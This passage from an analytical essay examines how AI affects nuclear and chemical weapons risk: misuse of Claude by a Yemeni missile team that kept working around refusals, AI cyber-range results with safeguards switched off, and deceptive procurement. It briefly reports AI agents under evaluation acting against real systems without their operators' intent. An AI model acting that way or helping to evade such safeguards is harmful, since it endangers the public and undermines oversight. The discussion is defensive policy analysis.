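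No one appears to have published a comparable trial in chemistry, though one could be run safely by having novices attempt a harmless compound that demands similar technique. The biological result may carry over, because both kinds of work require manual skill. But chemicals do not die or mutate, so a written procedure may take a beginner further with them than with living cells. Danzig's remark that a trained person can follow the recipe for a chemical weapon is consistent with this. The difference could be large enough to matter, but its size is currently a guess.

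### Missile software from Yemen

Anthropic's threat report describes what weapons builders actually used AI for in six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a team in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The team used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a role such as writing or checking code.

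Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours team members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts it could link to them, but by then they had built simulation tools that run without Claude. In one of the report's biological cases, a banned operator regained access within days.

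These people already had rockets and knew a fair amount about them. Anthropic found that in all four cases that involved building weapons, the users had the expertise and the hardware before they turned to AI. That supports describing AI as an "accelerator, not an equaliser", but it doesn't support the premise that knowledge is no longer scarce, because a programme with hardware to test was so short of engineers, or so keen to save on them, that it kept trying to get round a company's refusals.

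AI is unusually well suited to writing guidance software, because the product is code and a simulation can check much of it before anything flies. Purifying an agent or machining a metal part has neither advantage. In the terms used for nuclear and chemical weapons, the Yemeni team was working on D, the chance of delivery, and a state that already had a warhead could use the same help. The help is also improving. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that the models would have been worse at optimising missile or drone software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the six weapons cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

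Anthropic's threat report covers seven areas of misuse, and neither nuclear nor chemical weapons are among them. This omission is at best weak evidence that nobody tried, because Anthropic presents the cases as the most notable it found, not as a full count. It might also never have noticed a careful user who asked only ordinary-looking chemistry questions.

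## Cyber intrusion against nuclear and chemical controls

Breaking into computers suits AI for much the same reason that writing missile software does, because the product is code and the attacker soon finds out whether it works. Intrusion can also affect M, the chance of obtaining the material, where the nuclear version of the materials argument looks strongest. But an intruder with only data and access to computers still needs a person to move the material, and how much the intrusion helps that person depends on what it changed.

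### Four effects of an intrusion

An intruder could learn where material is and how its owners guard it, falsify the records that account for it, weaken the systems that protect it, or sabotage the process that makes or uses it.

| Effect | Physical act still needed to obtain material | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning where material is and how its owners guard it | Entering the site and carrying the material out | Guards and barriers, which still work against someone who knows about them |
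| Falsifying accounting records | Removing the material, most likely with an insider's help | Seals, cameras and inspectors who measure what is there |
| Weakening physical protection | Entering the site while the systems are down | Guards, mechanical locks and alarms that run separately |
| Sabotaging a process | The whole theft, since sabotage moves nothing to the attacker | Safety systems that do not depend on the same computers |

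The experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted worried most about information, much of which an attacker can get without intrusion. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its plants in licensing documents, environmental reviews and court cases. The volume of this material used to protect it, since few attackers could work through it all. An AI model can, and it might also guess the redacted parts. But some of the experts said software could already sift large collections before the latest AI, so they were unsure how much of this help is new.

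Knowing which site is weakest can raise M even if security stays the same at every site. Suppose, with invented values, that a theft has an average 0.02 chance of success across ten sites and a 0.08 chance at the weakest. A thief who picks a site at random has M = 0.02, while one who can identify the weakest has M = 0.08. Against a well-informed thief, a government gains more from improving security at its weakest site than from raising average security.

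False accounting records have a limited effect because inspectors also measure containers, check seals and review camera recordings, which an intruder in the accounting system has not altered. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, an accomplice has emptied five, and an intruder has made the records look complete. If inspectors measure 60 containers chosen at random, they have about an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If only one container is empty, the chance is 30 per cent, so inspectors need the seals and cameras as well.

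This check works only where inspectors have access. They cannot inspect most of the world's weapon-usable material, so the owner's staff have to measure it. False records are more dangerous in those cases, especially if an employee can remove material between two counts. An outsider without an accomplice could still create a discrepancy in the records when no material is missing. That would force a recount and might strain relations between governments, but it would not give the outsider any material.

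Nuclear sites avoid depending on any one system by using defence in depth, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as several independent layers of physical and computer security around each target. If each of four layers stops 80% of attempts, an attacker has a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) of getting past all four. But this calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two of the layers are cameras and door controls that run on the same network. An intruder who takes over that network has only the other two layers to get past, and a 4% chance of doing so. If attackers take over the network one time in ten, their overall chance is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.16%, or about 0.54%, more than three times the original figure.

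That is still a small chance, and somebody has to get in and out past armed guards. But shared computers can undo much of the benefit of having layers. Case Lackner and Kara therefore want plants to analyse physical and computer security together, since AI might help an attacker find a single fault that disables several systems. Air-gapping, which means keeping a control system off every outside network, restores some of the layers' independence, as does having guards treat a dead camera as an alarm.

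### The 2025 workshops

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops with nuclear security specialists and AI developers to work out what AI adds to these dangers. The workshops covered only human attackers who use AI to cause very severe harm. They focused on protecting sites and material, and left out weapon design because it is hard to make progress on it without classified information. They also left out attacks on the AI systems that nuclear plants use, though these attacks could matter more as plants adopt such systems.

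The specialists repeatedly named two outcomes as the worst, and both depend on access. One is the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a nuclear device. The other is sabotage of a nuclear facility that seriously harms people and the environment.

The participants identified three AI capabilities that might make access easier. AI could combine scattered public information to find weaknesses in a site. It could help an attacker plan, simulate and refine an attack on layered defences. It could also deceive staff with convincing messages or false operating data, and help find employees an attacker might recruit. The Forum calls this list preliminary and reports no tests of them.

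The Forum suggested putting most effort into strengthening sites instead of testing models, for several reasons. It claimed that the bottleneck is access to material, not knowledge. Developers also cannot build realistic tests without knowing how sites protect themselves, which is secret. Finally, the Forum found little specifically nuclear knowledge to test for, because the worrying abilities would also threaten other critical infrastructure.

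These are good reasons not to build a special nuclear test, but they do not apply to tests of a model's general skill at intrusion or deception. Such tests require no nuclear secrets and would help a site's security staff know what to prepare for. Case Lackner and Kara give a stronger reason for relying on sites' own security. Users can easily disable the safeguards on a model with openly published weights, so a site has to withstand an attacker with a capable model whatever the large developers do. They conclude that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work, though they still want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about sites.

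### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the strongest evidence that isolation and guards are not enough to protect a nuclear site from hackers. Security researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010 and found that it was designed to target the controls of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The controls were not connected to the internet, but the software still reached them and made centrifuges fail while the operators saw normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

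The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Each could do about 0.9 separative work units a year, so together they could do about 900, or a sixth of the work needed to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing.

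This was a large physical effect for a piece of software, but it gave the attackers no uranium. To get any, they would still have needed people to carry it out of a guarded plant. In the short run, the attack made fissile material scarcer by leaving Iran with fewer machines to produce it.

The false readings misled the operators, but IAEA inspectors were visiting Natanz throughout and counting the centrifuges. They could see that Iran was removing an unusual number of machines, though they did not know why. Their physical count remained reliable even while the plant's instruments were compromised.

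Stuxnet's makers also needed detailed intelligence about the plant and, according to press accounts, trials on real centrifuges. AI could now shorten the programming and might help with some of the intelligence, if enough of it is in public documents, but it cannot supply centrifuges for testing. A group without state backing would find the operation much easier than in 2009 but probably still could not carry it out.

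### The breach at the US nuclear weapons agency

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups exploiting the flaw and was still investigating others.

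The Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, said the attack had "minimally impacted" it. According to CPO Magazine, a spokesperson said that it had affected only a limited number of systems. The assurances about what the attackers took come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person who knew of no sensitive or classified information that had been compromised. The Washington Post's sources said that the breach had not exposed classified information.

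The attackers also entered the office systems of an NNSA plant in Kansas City that makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. ExecutiveBiz reports that they did not reach its production systems, which specialists think the plant probably keeps isolated. If so, isolation worked here, but this was a weak test of it because the attack was on document-sharing software and the attackers may not have been looking for production systems.

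These intrusions did not bring anyone closer to removing fissile material. The intruders could have gained only information, and the public statements do not rule out that they copied some unclassified information. Even unclassified documents could help a thief if an AI model can draw conclusions from many of them together.

### What AI models did on simulated networks in 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI models can get without human help on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The results improved quickly in 2026.

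| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April | none |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | none |
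| | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to a nuclear or chemical plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that in April the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished the range in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Both early ranges lacked active defenders, and the model began with access to the network.

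AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

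AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

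To test frontier AI models against industrial equipment, the consultancy Booz Allen built an isolated imitation of a manufacturing plant, with real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm, and set eight goals for an attacker. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight and moved the arm in the last test. They had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but they often found another way. They mostly used methods a skilled engineer would know, and the main gain was speed. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

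Booz Allen sells security services and designed the plant, the goals and the test, so the perfect result needs independent confirmation. The testbed also represented a factory, not a nuclear site. Still, this result and the Cooling Tower result make it hard to argue that industrial equipment is too unfamiliar for general-purpose models.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that in several incidents in 2026, in its own tests and others', AI agents under evaluation also acted against real systems in ways their operators had not intended. Publicly known criminal use is less advanced. The industrial security company Dragos reported in May that an attacker had used commercial AI against several Mexican government organisations and identified a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial controls. Dragos found no evidence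 that the attacker reached those controls.

### From test networks to guarded sites

Zero Energy uses no cloud services. AISI calls this rare among companies today, but an air-gapped plant couldn't use them either. Zero Energy is a poor guide to how well isolation works, because the setup error let the models reach protected systems without first compromising the machines meant to block them. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to start models both outside and inside the network. Until then, the twelve successes out of twelve are evidence about what a model can do once it is inside the network.

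An air gap also separates the attacker's AI from the target. The largest models run in data centres, and they succeeded on the test ranges through many hours of trial and error. To attack a network with no outside connection, an attacker would have to prepare the software in advance and get it inside, as Stuxnet's makers did. The software could not then use a model unless someone had also opened a connection or brought a smaller model in. AI would therefore probably help mainly with preparation, and would lose much of the adaptability that made its test results impressive.

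Some plants are less isolated than their designers intended. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, on the NCSC's annual report, notes that critical sectors such as energy run many old systems never meant for the internet. The report covers infrastructure in general, and stores of weapon-usable material are probably much better protected than an average power company. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret, for good reason.

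A model may cross a network in 16 minutes, but even a fully successful intrusion leaves the slower work of a theft to people, who have to travel to the site, get through barriers and carry the material away while guards respond. The four-layer example suggests that better intrusion raises M by roughly a few times at a site whose layers share a network, and by much less where they don't. The gain would be greater for sabotage of a nuclear plant, because the attacker has nothing to carry away, though Case Lackner and Kara still expect physical access to be necessary at the highest-risk sites.

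It is unclear how long the developers' safeguards will slow such attackers. Haigh estimated that openly published models were four to six months behind the leading ones, and expected them to reach Astra's level of cyber skill during 2027. Site operators usually take years to replace control systems, so many of today's systems will still be in use when those models are released.

### Why chemical sites are softer targets

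NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors more than it changes their goals. Scale matters most where there are many modest targets. If an automated intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of working at any one site, trying it on 300 chemical companies gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, whereas trying it on five fissile material stores gives about 5 per cent. Assuming equal chances overstates the attacker's odds at the nuclear stores, which are better defended.

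Some of this difference is deliberate. Under what nuclear specialists call a graded approach, the most dangerous material gets the strictest protection. Governments apply similar reasoning across industries, and a solvent warehouse doesn't need the same protection as a plutonium vault. But the gap also reflects neglect. The United States has had no federal security standards for high-risk chemical sites since 2023. One consultant quoted by ITPro says the businesses most exposed to cyber attack are often in less regulated sectors, though he was not speaking specifically about chemicals.

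Chemicals also leave their sites legally every day. If an intruder alters a distributor's records, honest staff may hand over the material, so the seller's knowledge of its customers has to be the independent check. Plutonium, by contrast, moves rarely and under guard, and officials at both ends expect it. Industrial chemicals are also measured less closely than plutonium. A plant that handles 200 tonnes a year and measures it to within half a per cent cannot tell from its totals whether a tonne is missing.

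For common industrial chemicals, though, an intruder gains little, because M is already close to one and buying the chemical is easier than hacking for it. Intrusion would help more with scheduled precursors, where licences and suspicious sellers keep M lower. Even then, the intruder would have only an ingredient and would still face all the difficulties of production and dispersal that defeated Aum Shinrikyo.

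Sabotage avoids those difficulties because the chemical is already in a tank near people. According to Help Net Security, attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine power plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, and none caused a toxic release. At a chemical plant, the last barrier to a release may be a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the plant's computers. A plant that relies on software on its control network to relieve pressure lacks that independent barrier.

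## Deceptive procurement and hidden programmes

Someone who cannot steal what they need for a weapon may still be able to buy it from a seller who believes the sale is lawful. Governments try to prevent this by checking buyers, but most checks start from what the buyer tells them. AI is good at producing plausible documents and letters, so deceptive buying is one of the more likely ways it could raise M, the chance of obtaining the material.

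### How governments check a purchase

An exporter who wants to ship a controlled item must tell the licensing authority what the item is, who is buying it and what for. Officials check the answers against lists of barred companies and intelligence. For sensitive goods, they usually also want an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user, states the purpose and promises not to resell without permission. Officials can visit the buyer after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be, but they only have enough staff to do this for a small share of shipments.

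Catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods, depend on the seller noticing something odd, such as a customer who cannot explain what the product is for. Many governments ask companies to report suspicious enquiries even if they refuse the order, because the same buyer will probably try another company. If the goods have already left, governments can attempt interdiction by asking a port or a shipping line to stop them. The United States and ten other countries set up the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to make this kind of cooperation routine.

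A false certificate may satisfy a licensing officer who sees only the paperwork, but it is much less likely to fool a seller who knows the trade well or an intelligence service already watching the buyer.

### The Khan network

The best-known case of nuclear procurement by deception is the network of A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm with access to European centrifuge designs. He took the designs to Pakistan, which then bought much of its equipment from companies in Europe. From about 1987, Khan and his associates used the same contacts to sell to other governments. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts, and North Korea received centrifuges and technical help. Libya, which became a customer in 1997, ordered equipment for a whole enrichment plant and received drawings of a weapon.

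Khan's export business ran for about sixteen years. American and British intelligence services eventually penetrated it, and in October 2003 they persuaded the owner of a ship bound for Libya to divert it to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Two months later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports of weapons-related goods and to keep them from non-state groups.

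Large-scale procurement fraud therefore worked long before language models existed. But all of Khan's known customers were states. A government can pay for hundreds of shipments, has somewhere to build a plant and can continue its programme after losing a cargo. The network sold mainly equipment and designs, and there is no public evidence that it sold fissile material. Its customers still had to enrich uranium themselves, which Libya never managed.

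Licensing offices let many of the network's purchases through, but informants and intelligence exposed it. Every middleman and workshop owner might have talked. If AI could do the work of some of those people, a future network would have fewer potential informants, though it would still need people to make, pack and receive the parts.

### Undercover tests of American licensing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested several times whether someone posing as a legitimate buyer could obtain radioactive sources in the United States. Hospitals use such sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to find flaws in welds. They cannot be used to make a nuclear explosive, so the concern is that someone could use them in a dirty bomb.

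An international scale sorts radioactive sources into five categories, which are separate from the Category I used for fissile material. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a category 3 quantity is between one and ten times the amount that could permanently injure somebody. Category 2 runs from ten to a thousand times that amount, and category 1 is anything larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which shares the licensing of these materials with 39 states, requires sellers to verify a buyer's licence for categories 1 and 2. When GAO ran its tests, a seller of a category 3 source could rely on a paper licence.

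| Year of report | What GAO tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A fictitious company obtained a real licence, which GAO altered | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Three fictitious companies applied for licences | One succeeded; GAO altered its licence, and sellers agreed to supply more than it had allowed |
| 2022 | Shell companies placed orders using forged licences | Two sellers shipped category 3 sources; a third order failed |

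NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* dates the GAO applications described in the 2016 report to the first half of 2015. GAO's *Nuclear Security* concludes that the controls worked in two of three cases, but that in the third the auditors could have built up a category 2 quantity from several category 3 orders. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, stressed in his reply that only one attempt had succeeded. He also acknowledged that the altered licence could have let GAO obtain twice the quantity the regulator had authorised, and that the larger amount would have required extra security.

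In the 2022 test, GAO used forged licences instead of applying to a regulator for real ones. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that GAO set up five shell companies in four states and that the third order failed because the forgery was discovered. GAO paid for the other two shipments and refused them on delivery, so the sources never left the control of the sellers and carriers. The test proves that such a purchase was possible, but it gives little evidence of how often one would work, because two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent.

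The rules have been slow to change. The NRC carried out all three recommendations from 2007, but GAO found in 2016 that one of the changes was not effective. By July 2022 the NRC had carried out none of the recommendations from 2016. After the latest test, it reminded sellers of their duties and pointed to a rule it was already preparing. According to an NRC notice (2024), its staff's December 2022 draft "would have" made sellers verify category 3 licences with the NRC's system or the authority that issued them. That wording suggests that the commissioners did not adopt the draft unchanged.

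The agency has since begun to rewrite its regulations more widely. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes new security rules for category 1 and 2 sources, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version. A separate NRC proposal (2026) would make licensing many radioactive materials less burdensome and remove requirements the agency considers unnecessary. Neither proposal's summary mentions stricter checks on category 3 purchases, although GAO first showed at least fifteen years earlier that an altered licence could work.

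These GAO tests are weak evidence about fissile material. The few organisations that hold weapon-usable uranium know one another, and governments approve each transfer, so no supplier ships it to a new customer on the basis of a paper licence alone. The tests are more relevant to chemical precursors, which many companies sell to many lawful customers. Some rules regulate precursors only above a set quantity, so several small purchases may add up to an amount that would have drawn more attention as a single order. But GAO did not test chemical suppliers, who work under different rules and may know their customers better. Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies in the 1990s, when the rules were much looser than they are today.

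### What AI adds to a false purchase

GAO used only publicly available technology and information, and it received its last shipment in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. A competent person could already produce a convincing false licence, so AI can't improve much on the quality of a single forgery. But it can reduce the work involved, so one person could run many invented companies at once, each with its own website, history and correspondence, in the seller's language.

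In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a commentary that TIME published and RAND excerpted, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that advanced AI can help people bypass export controls and hide their tracks, "allowing anyone to circumvent international guardrails without detection". They offer no case or test in support, and the claim is too strong, since even GAO's professional investigators had one of three orders refused. They are more persuasive in their main argument, which is that developers and governments have concentrated on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and have neglected states, organised groups and chemical weapons. Procurement matters most for these neglected actors and weapons.

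Bajema and Zarka are more cautious. Their respondents thought AI could help a chemical weapons builder find raw materials, plan purchases and pose as a legitimate company, and they rated generative AI as especially useful for deception. They also thought false or unreliable answers would limit AI's value. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka accept that AI may help with covert sourcing but find that it does not much reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme. Unreliable answers matter less as models improve, but a buyer still needs money, an address and someone to receive the goods.

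Each additional false order gives the buyer another chance to succeed, but also gives a seller another chance to raise the alarm. Suppose, with invented values, that an order has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of being reported to the authorities, and that the seller otherwise declines. If one report is enough for the authorities to stop all the buyer's efforts, the chance of succeeding before the first report is at most 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent, however many orders the buyer places. If each order comes from a separate identity and nobody connects them, twenty orders give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The danger from AI lies mostly in the second case, where false identities are easy enough to create that the buyer can use each one only once.

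By the same arithmetic, controls are more likely to expose a project that needs many different items. If each purchase had a 20 per cent chance of being reported, a buyer would complete fifty purchases without a report about once in 70,000 tries. An enrichment plant needs far more than fifty controlled parts, while a small chemical attack might take only a few purchases. But Khan's network made a great many purchases and lasted for years, so either sellers reported far less often than this or governments failed to act on the reports. In 2011, Norway's security service failed to act on the customs report about the Oslo bomber.

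Checking a licence with the issuing authority exposes even a convincing forgery, because the seller no longer has to judge the document by its appearance. GAO recommended this check for category 3 sources. The check does not stop a front company that has obtained a genuine licence, as GAO's did in the first two tests. To stop that, the regulator has to examine the company itself.

AI can also help detect deceptive procurement. According to Allison and Herzog, intelligence agencies already use pattern recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. Such software could link orders that no single seller would find suspicious, for instance by showing that the buying companies share an owner or that the goods end up in the same place. Bajema and Zarka recommend investing in these tools but stress that AI is only as good as its data. That limit applies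 to defenders too, because few cases of weapons procurement are known, and a program that learns from them will be best at recognising methods that buyers have already used.

The useful records are also scattered. Sellers see the orders, banks see the payments, governments hold the intelligence, and AI developers can see when a user asks for help with a suspicious purchase. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people from government and industry who hold security clearances would examine such information together. The partnerships would need strict rules on privacy and commercial secrets, which the commentary does not cover.

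Deception can also involve a false seller instead of a false buyer. At the launch of a report on AI and the nuclear supply chain, Sarah Case Lackner warned that widely available models could help malicious actors infiltrate the companies that supply nuclear facilities, according to the VCDNP, the Vienna centre where she works. A group that got a compromised component into a plant might weaken the systems that protect its nuclear material, even though the group would be no closer to possessing any.

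### A model of the race between hiding and finding

A state that has bought its equipment in secret still has to hide the plant. Allison and Herzog model this as a race between technologies that enable proliferation, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that detect it, such as satellites and the analysis of trade data. They give each side a score. P is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection, D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence services to find it, and the difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

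RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, the starting year, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index is −30 and the detectors are well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which stands for the limits that physics and material supply impose even on a state with excellent AI:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The three AI scenarios differ in the growth rate g. In "Limited AI", models stall at about the level of a capable graduate student, and P follows the pace of earlier technologies, with a nominal doubling time of 36 months. In "Disruptive AI", commercial progress is steady and the doubling time is 25 months. In "Transformative AI", AI helps to build better AI and the doubling time is 7 months. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis.

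The index determines the chance that the detectors find a secret programme:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 is a floor, since some chance of discovery always remains. The article also prints a simpler version with the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as proliferators pull ahead, but the published results fit the version given here. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. R, the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, is that rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over the ten years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in that period is 1 − e^(−R).

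Allison and Herzog then vary two things. In the "opportunistic" version, more states try once hiding looks easy, so the rate of attempts rises towards four times its starting value as the index passes 40. In the "moonshot" version, governments invest early and heavily in detection, and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

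| Scenario | Basic version | Opportunistic | Moonshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progresses moderately. If it progresses very fast, they expect more from controls on the technology itself, such as limits on releasing model weights, and from reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

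### How much the scores can bear

Allison and Herzog acknowledge that P and D are abstract, but the percentages look like measurements, so it is worth checking where they come from.

Nobody has measured a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme, so no data could show it doubling. The article's 36-month doubling time is based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, for which it cites a study of patents. The 25-month figure is the time between the releases of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, which does not show that anything doubled. The 7-month figure describes how fast some AI capabilities have grown. An AI model that can do twice as much engineering work may shorten a secret programme, but it does not halve the plant's need for uranium, power and staff, or the number of people who might inform on it. The ceiling of 120 allows for these limits only in that growth eventually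 stops.

Under the formula, the detection rate falls sharply as the detectors lose their lead. They find 89 per cent of programmes when they lead by 5 points, but 21 per cent when they trail by 5. At today's assumed lead of 30 points, detection is practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with inspectors largely missing Iraq's programme before 1991. Almost all the risk therefore arises after P overtakes D, and each year after that adds 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to the expected number of undetected attempts. The scores cross after about 6.3 years in Limited AI, 4.4 in Disruptive AI and 1.1 in Transformative AI. Multiplying the years that remain by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, compared with published values of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40.

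The basic version of the model thus mostly converts a crossing date into a probability, and that probability has a maximum. Even if AI progressed so fast that the scores crossed on the first day, the expected number of undetected attempts would be 0.45, which gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one. Progress faster than a doubling every 7 months would therefore hardly change the Transformative result unless more states also decided to try.

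The crossing date depends heavily on the starting scores, at least when AI progress is slow. Starting P at 14 instead of 20 widens the detectors' lead by a fifth. In Limited AI, the scores then cross after 8.7 years, and the expected number falls from 0.17 to about 0.06. Allison and Herzog describe their results as stable to a change of that size, which is true of Transformative AI, where the number falls only from 0.40 to 0.39. Narrowing the lead matters more. Kemp argued in 2014 that small centrifuge plants were already very hard to find. If he is right and the two sides start level at 50, the expected number is about 0.44 even in Limited AI. The choice of starting scores can make more difference than the choice among the three AI futures.

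Allison and Herzog also assume in their scenarios that AI helps only proliferators. In the Transformative AI scenario, the proliferators' score rises sixfold within the decade, while detection gains the same 9 points as in the scenario where AI stalls. Their reason is that companies develop general AI quickly for commercial ends, while inspectorates adopt new tools slowly. They mention that AI might greatly improve surveillance, but none of the scenarios links detection to the pace of AI. The detection score, D, also can never fall, although detection has declined in Iran since the inspectors lost access.

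The moonshot's good result under Limited AI depends on the count stopping at ten years. P would overtake the improved detectors after 10.3 years, so the extra investment only delays the danger. The article is also inconsistent about raising the detection floor, one of the measures it recommends most strongly. It says that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by its own equations the expected number would fall by only about 6 per cent, because the chance of escaping detection drops from 90 to 85 per cent.

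The rate of attempts is no more certain. Allison and Herzog give each of ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of making an attempt each year, or 0.05 attempts a year in total. They check this against the two secret programmes that began and were discovered between 1991 and 2024, which give a rate of 0.06 a year. That rate would be too low if any others stayed hidden. The largest figure in the table, 76 per cent, also assumes up to four times as many attempts, an increase that the article presents as plausible but for which it cites no precedent.

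The qualitative argument still holds without the scores. Commercial technology improves continuously while inspectorates improve in steps, so a gap could open before anyone responds, and detection equipment that takes years to develop has to be ordered early. The model gives little support to any particular probability, or to the claim that faster AI matters more than the political reasons for seeking a bomb.

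### How inspectorates use AI

Inspectors have begun to use AI, mostly to save time. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA described the agency's tools to an OPCW working group in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Some states still send their reports on paper, and software now extracts the data for a person to check. Staff use AI every day to transcribe, translate and sort open-source information. They also use ChatSG, a chatbot that runs on the agency's own secure computers, to summarise documents and find information.

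The tools most relevant to detecting secret work are less mature. Schneeweiss described prototypes that search satellite images for new buildings and other changes, and others that flag relevant events in surveillance data. A year earlier, an IAEA official had told Defense News that machine learning already made video surveillance more efficient, for example by alerting staff when somebody unexpectedly moved a cask of radioactive material. Both accounts may be accurate if the agency uses such software in a few places and is still developing it for others. A person reviews what the software finds, and Schneeweiss said that human experts still make the decisions.

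Saving time is valuable for the IAEA because the material under its safeguards grew by a quarter in the decade to 2024 while its resources stayed limited. Staff who spend less time on routine footage can spend more on inspections. But Schneeweiss expected AI to take over easy tasks, not to exceed human abilities. That is far from the moonshot in Allison and Herzog's model. Software that recognises new buildings would also have trouble detecting the kind of plant Kemp described, because it could fit inside an existing building.

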